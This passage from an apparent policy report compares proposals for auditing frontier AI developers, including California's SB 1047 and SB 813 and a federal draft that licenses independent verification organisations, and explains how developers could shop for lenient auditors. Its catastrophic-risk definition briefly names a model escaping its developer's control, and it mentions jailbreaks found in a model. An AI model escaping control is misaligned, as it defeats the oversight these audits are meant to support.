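| Central payment | Pollution audits, in the Gujarat trial and under Odisha's 2017 order; the levy that funds the PCAOB, though not the auditors it inspects |
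| Penalty for missing faults | The PCAOB's power to fine audit firms for deficient work |

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The developer would have chosen the auditor, published a redacted report and given the state's attorney general access to the full one. The governor vetoed the bill. A later California law, Senate Bill 53, instead requires large developers to disclose to what extent they use outside evaluators.

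Another California bill, Senate Bill 813, came closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. As introduced in 2025, it proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification without requiring it. But a lenient certifier would have given them the same legal protection as a strict one, so the state would have had to watch the certifiers closely.

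The most detailed federal design for private audits came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 2 June. Trump signed his order on voluntary early access for the government the same day, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The draft relies on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would need a licence to audit.

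These organisations would audit whether a developer had complied with the draft's rules on transparency and verification, and assess whether its safety policies, monitoring and repairs were adequate. The adequacy assessment goes well beyond the accord, which only requires an auditor to check that controls work as the company intended. The draft defines a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in yearly revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million is classed as "large".

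The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. These ways include helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaping its developer's control.

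Auditors would struggle to apply that test consistently. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $10 billion and could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. An auditor who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent expects a loss of $1 billion and passes the developer. Another who puts it at 15 per cent expects a loss of $15 billion and fails it. No current test can reliably settle which estimate is right, so a developer that could choose its auditor would have good reason to ask for auditors' estimates first. Licensing limits who may audit, but it does not prevent this kind of shopping unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

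The draft's definitions suit fast-changing models better in one respect, because much of the assessment concerns the developer's safety policies and practices, which should change less often than its models. However, the draft counts a change to a model's deployment as a "substantial modification" only if the change is significant and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition gives examples, such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature, but leaves open how to decide whether a new assessment is necessary.

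The system proposed in the draft would also take time to set up. The draft gives the Commerce Department 60 days after enactment to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, and three more months to appoint its director. Auditors would also need licences before they could start. The Center's duties would include analysing the audit reports and using them to develop guidelines, which would let it learn from failures across the industry.

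Later proposals rely more on the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One is a revision of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the act, as it stood in August, was a meaningful step, but that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

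Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. AISI had no power to require this when it found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would not choose who examined them. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and the government would have to compete with developers and private testers for skilled evaluators.
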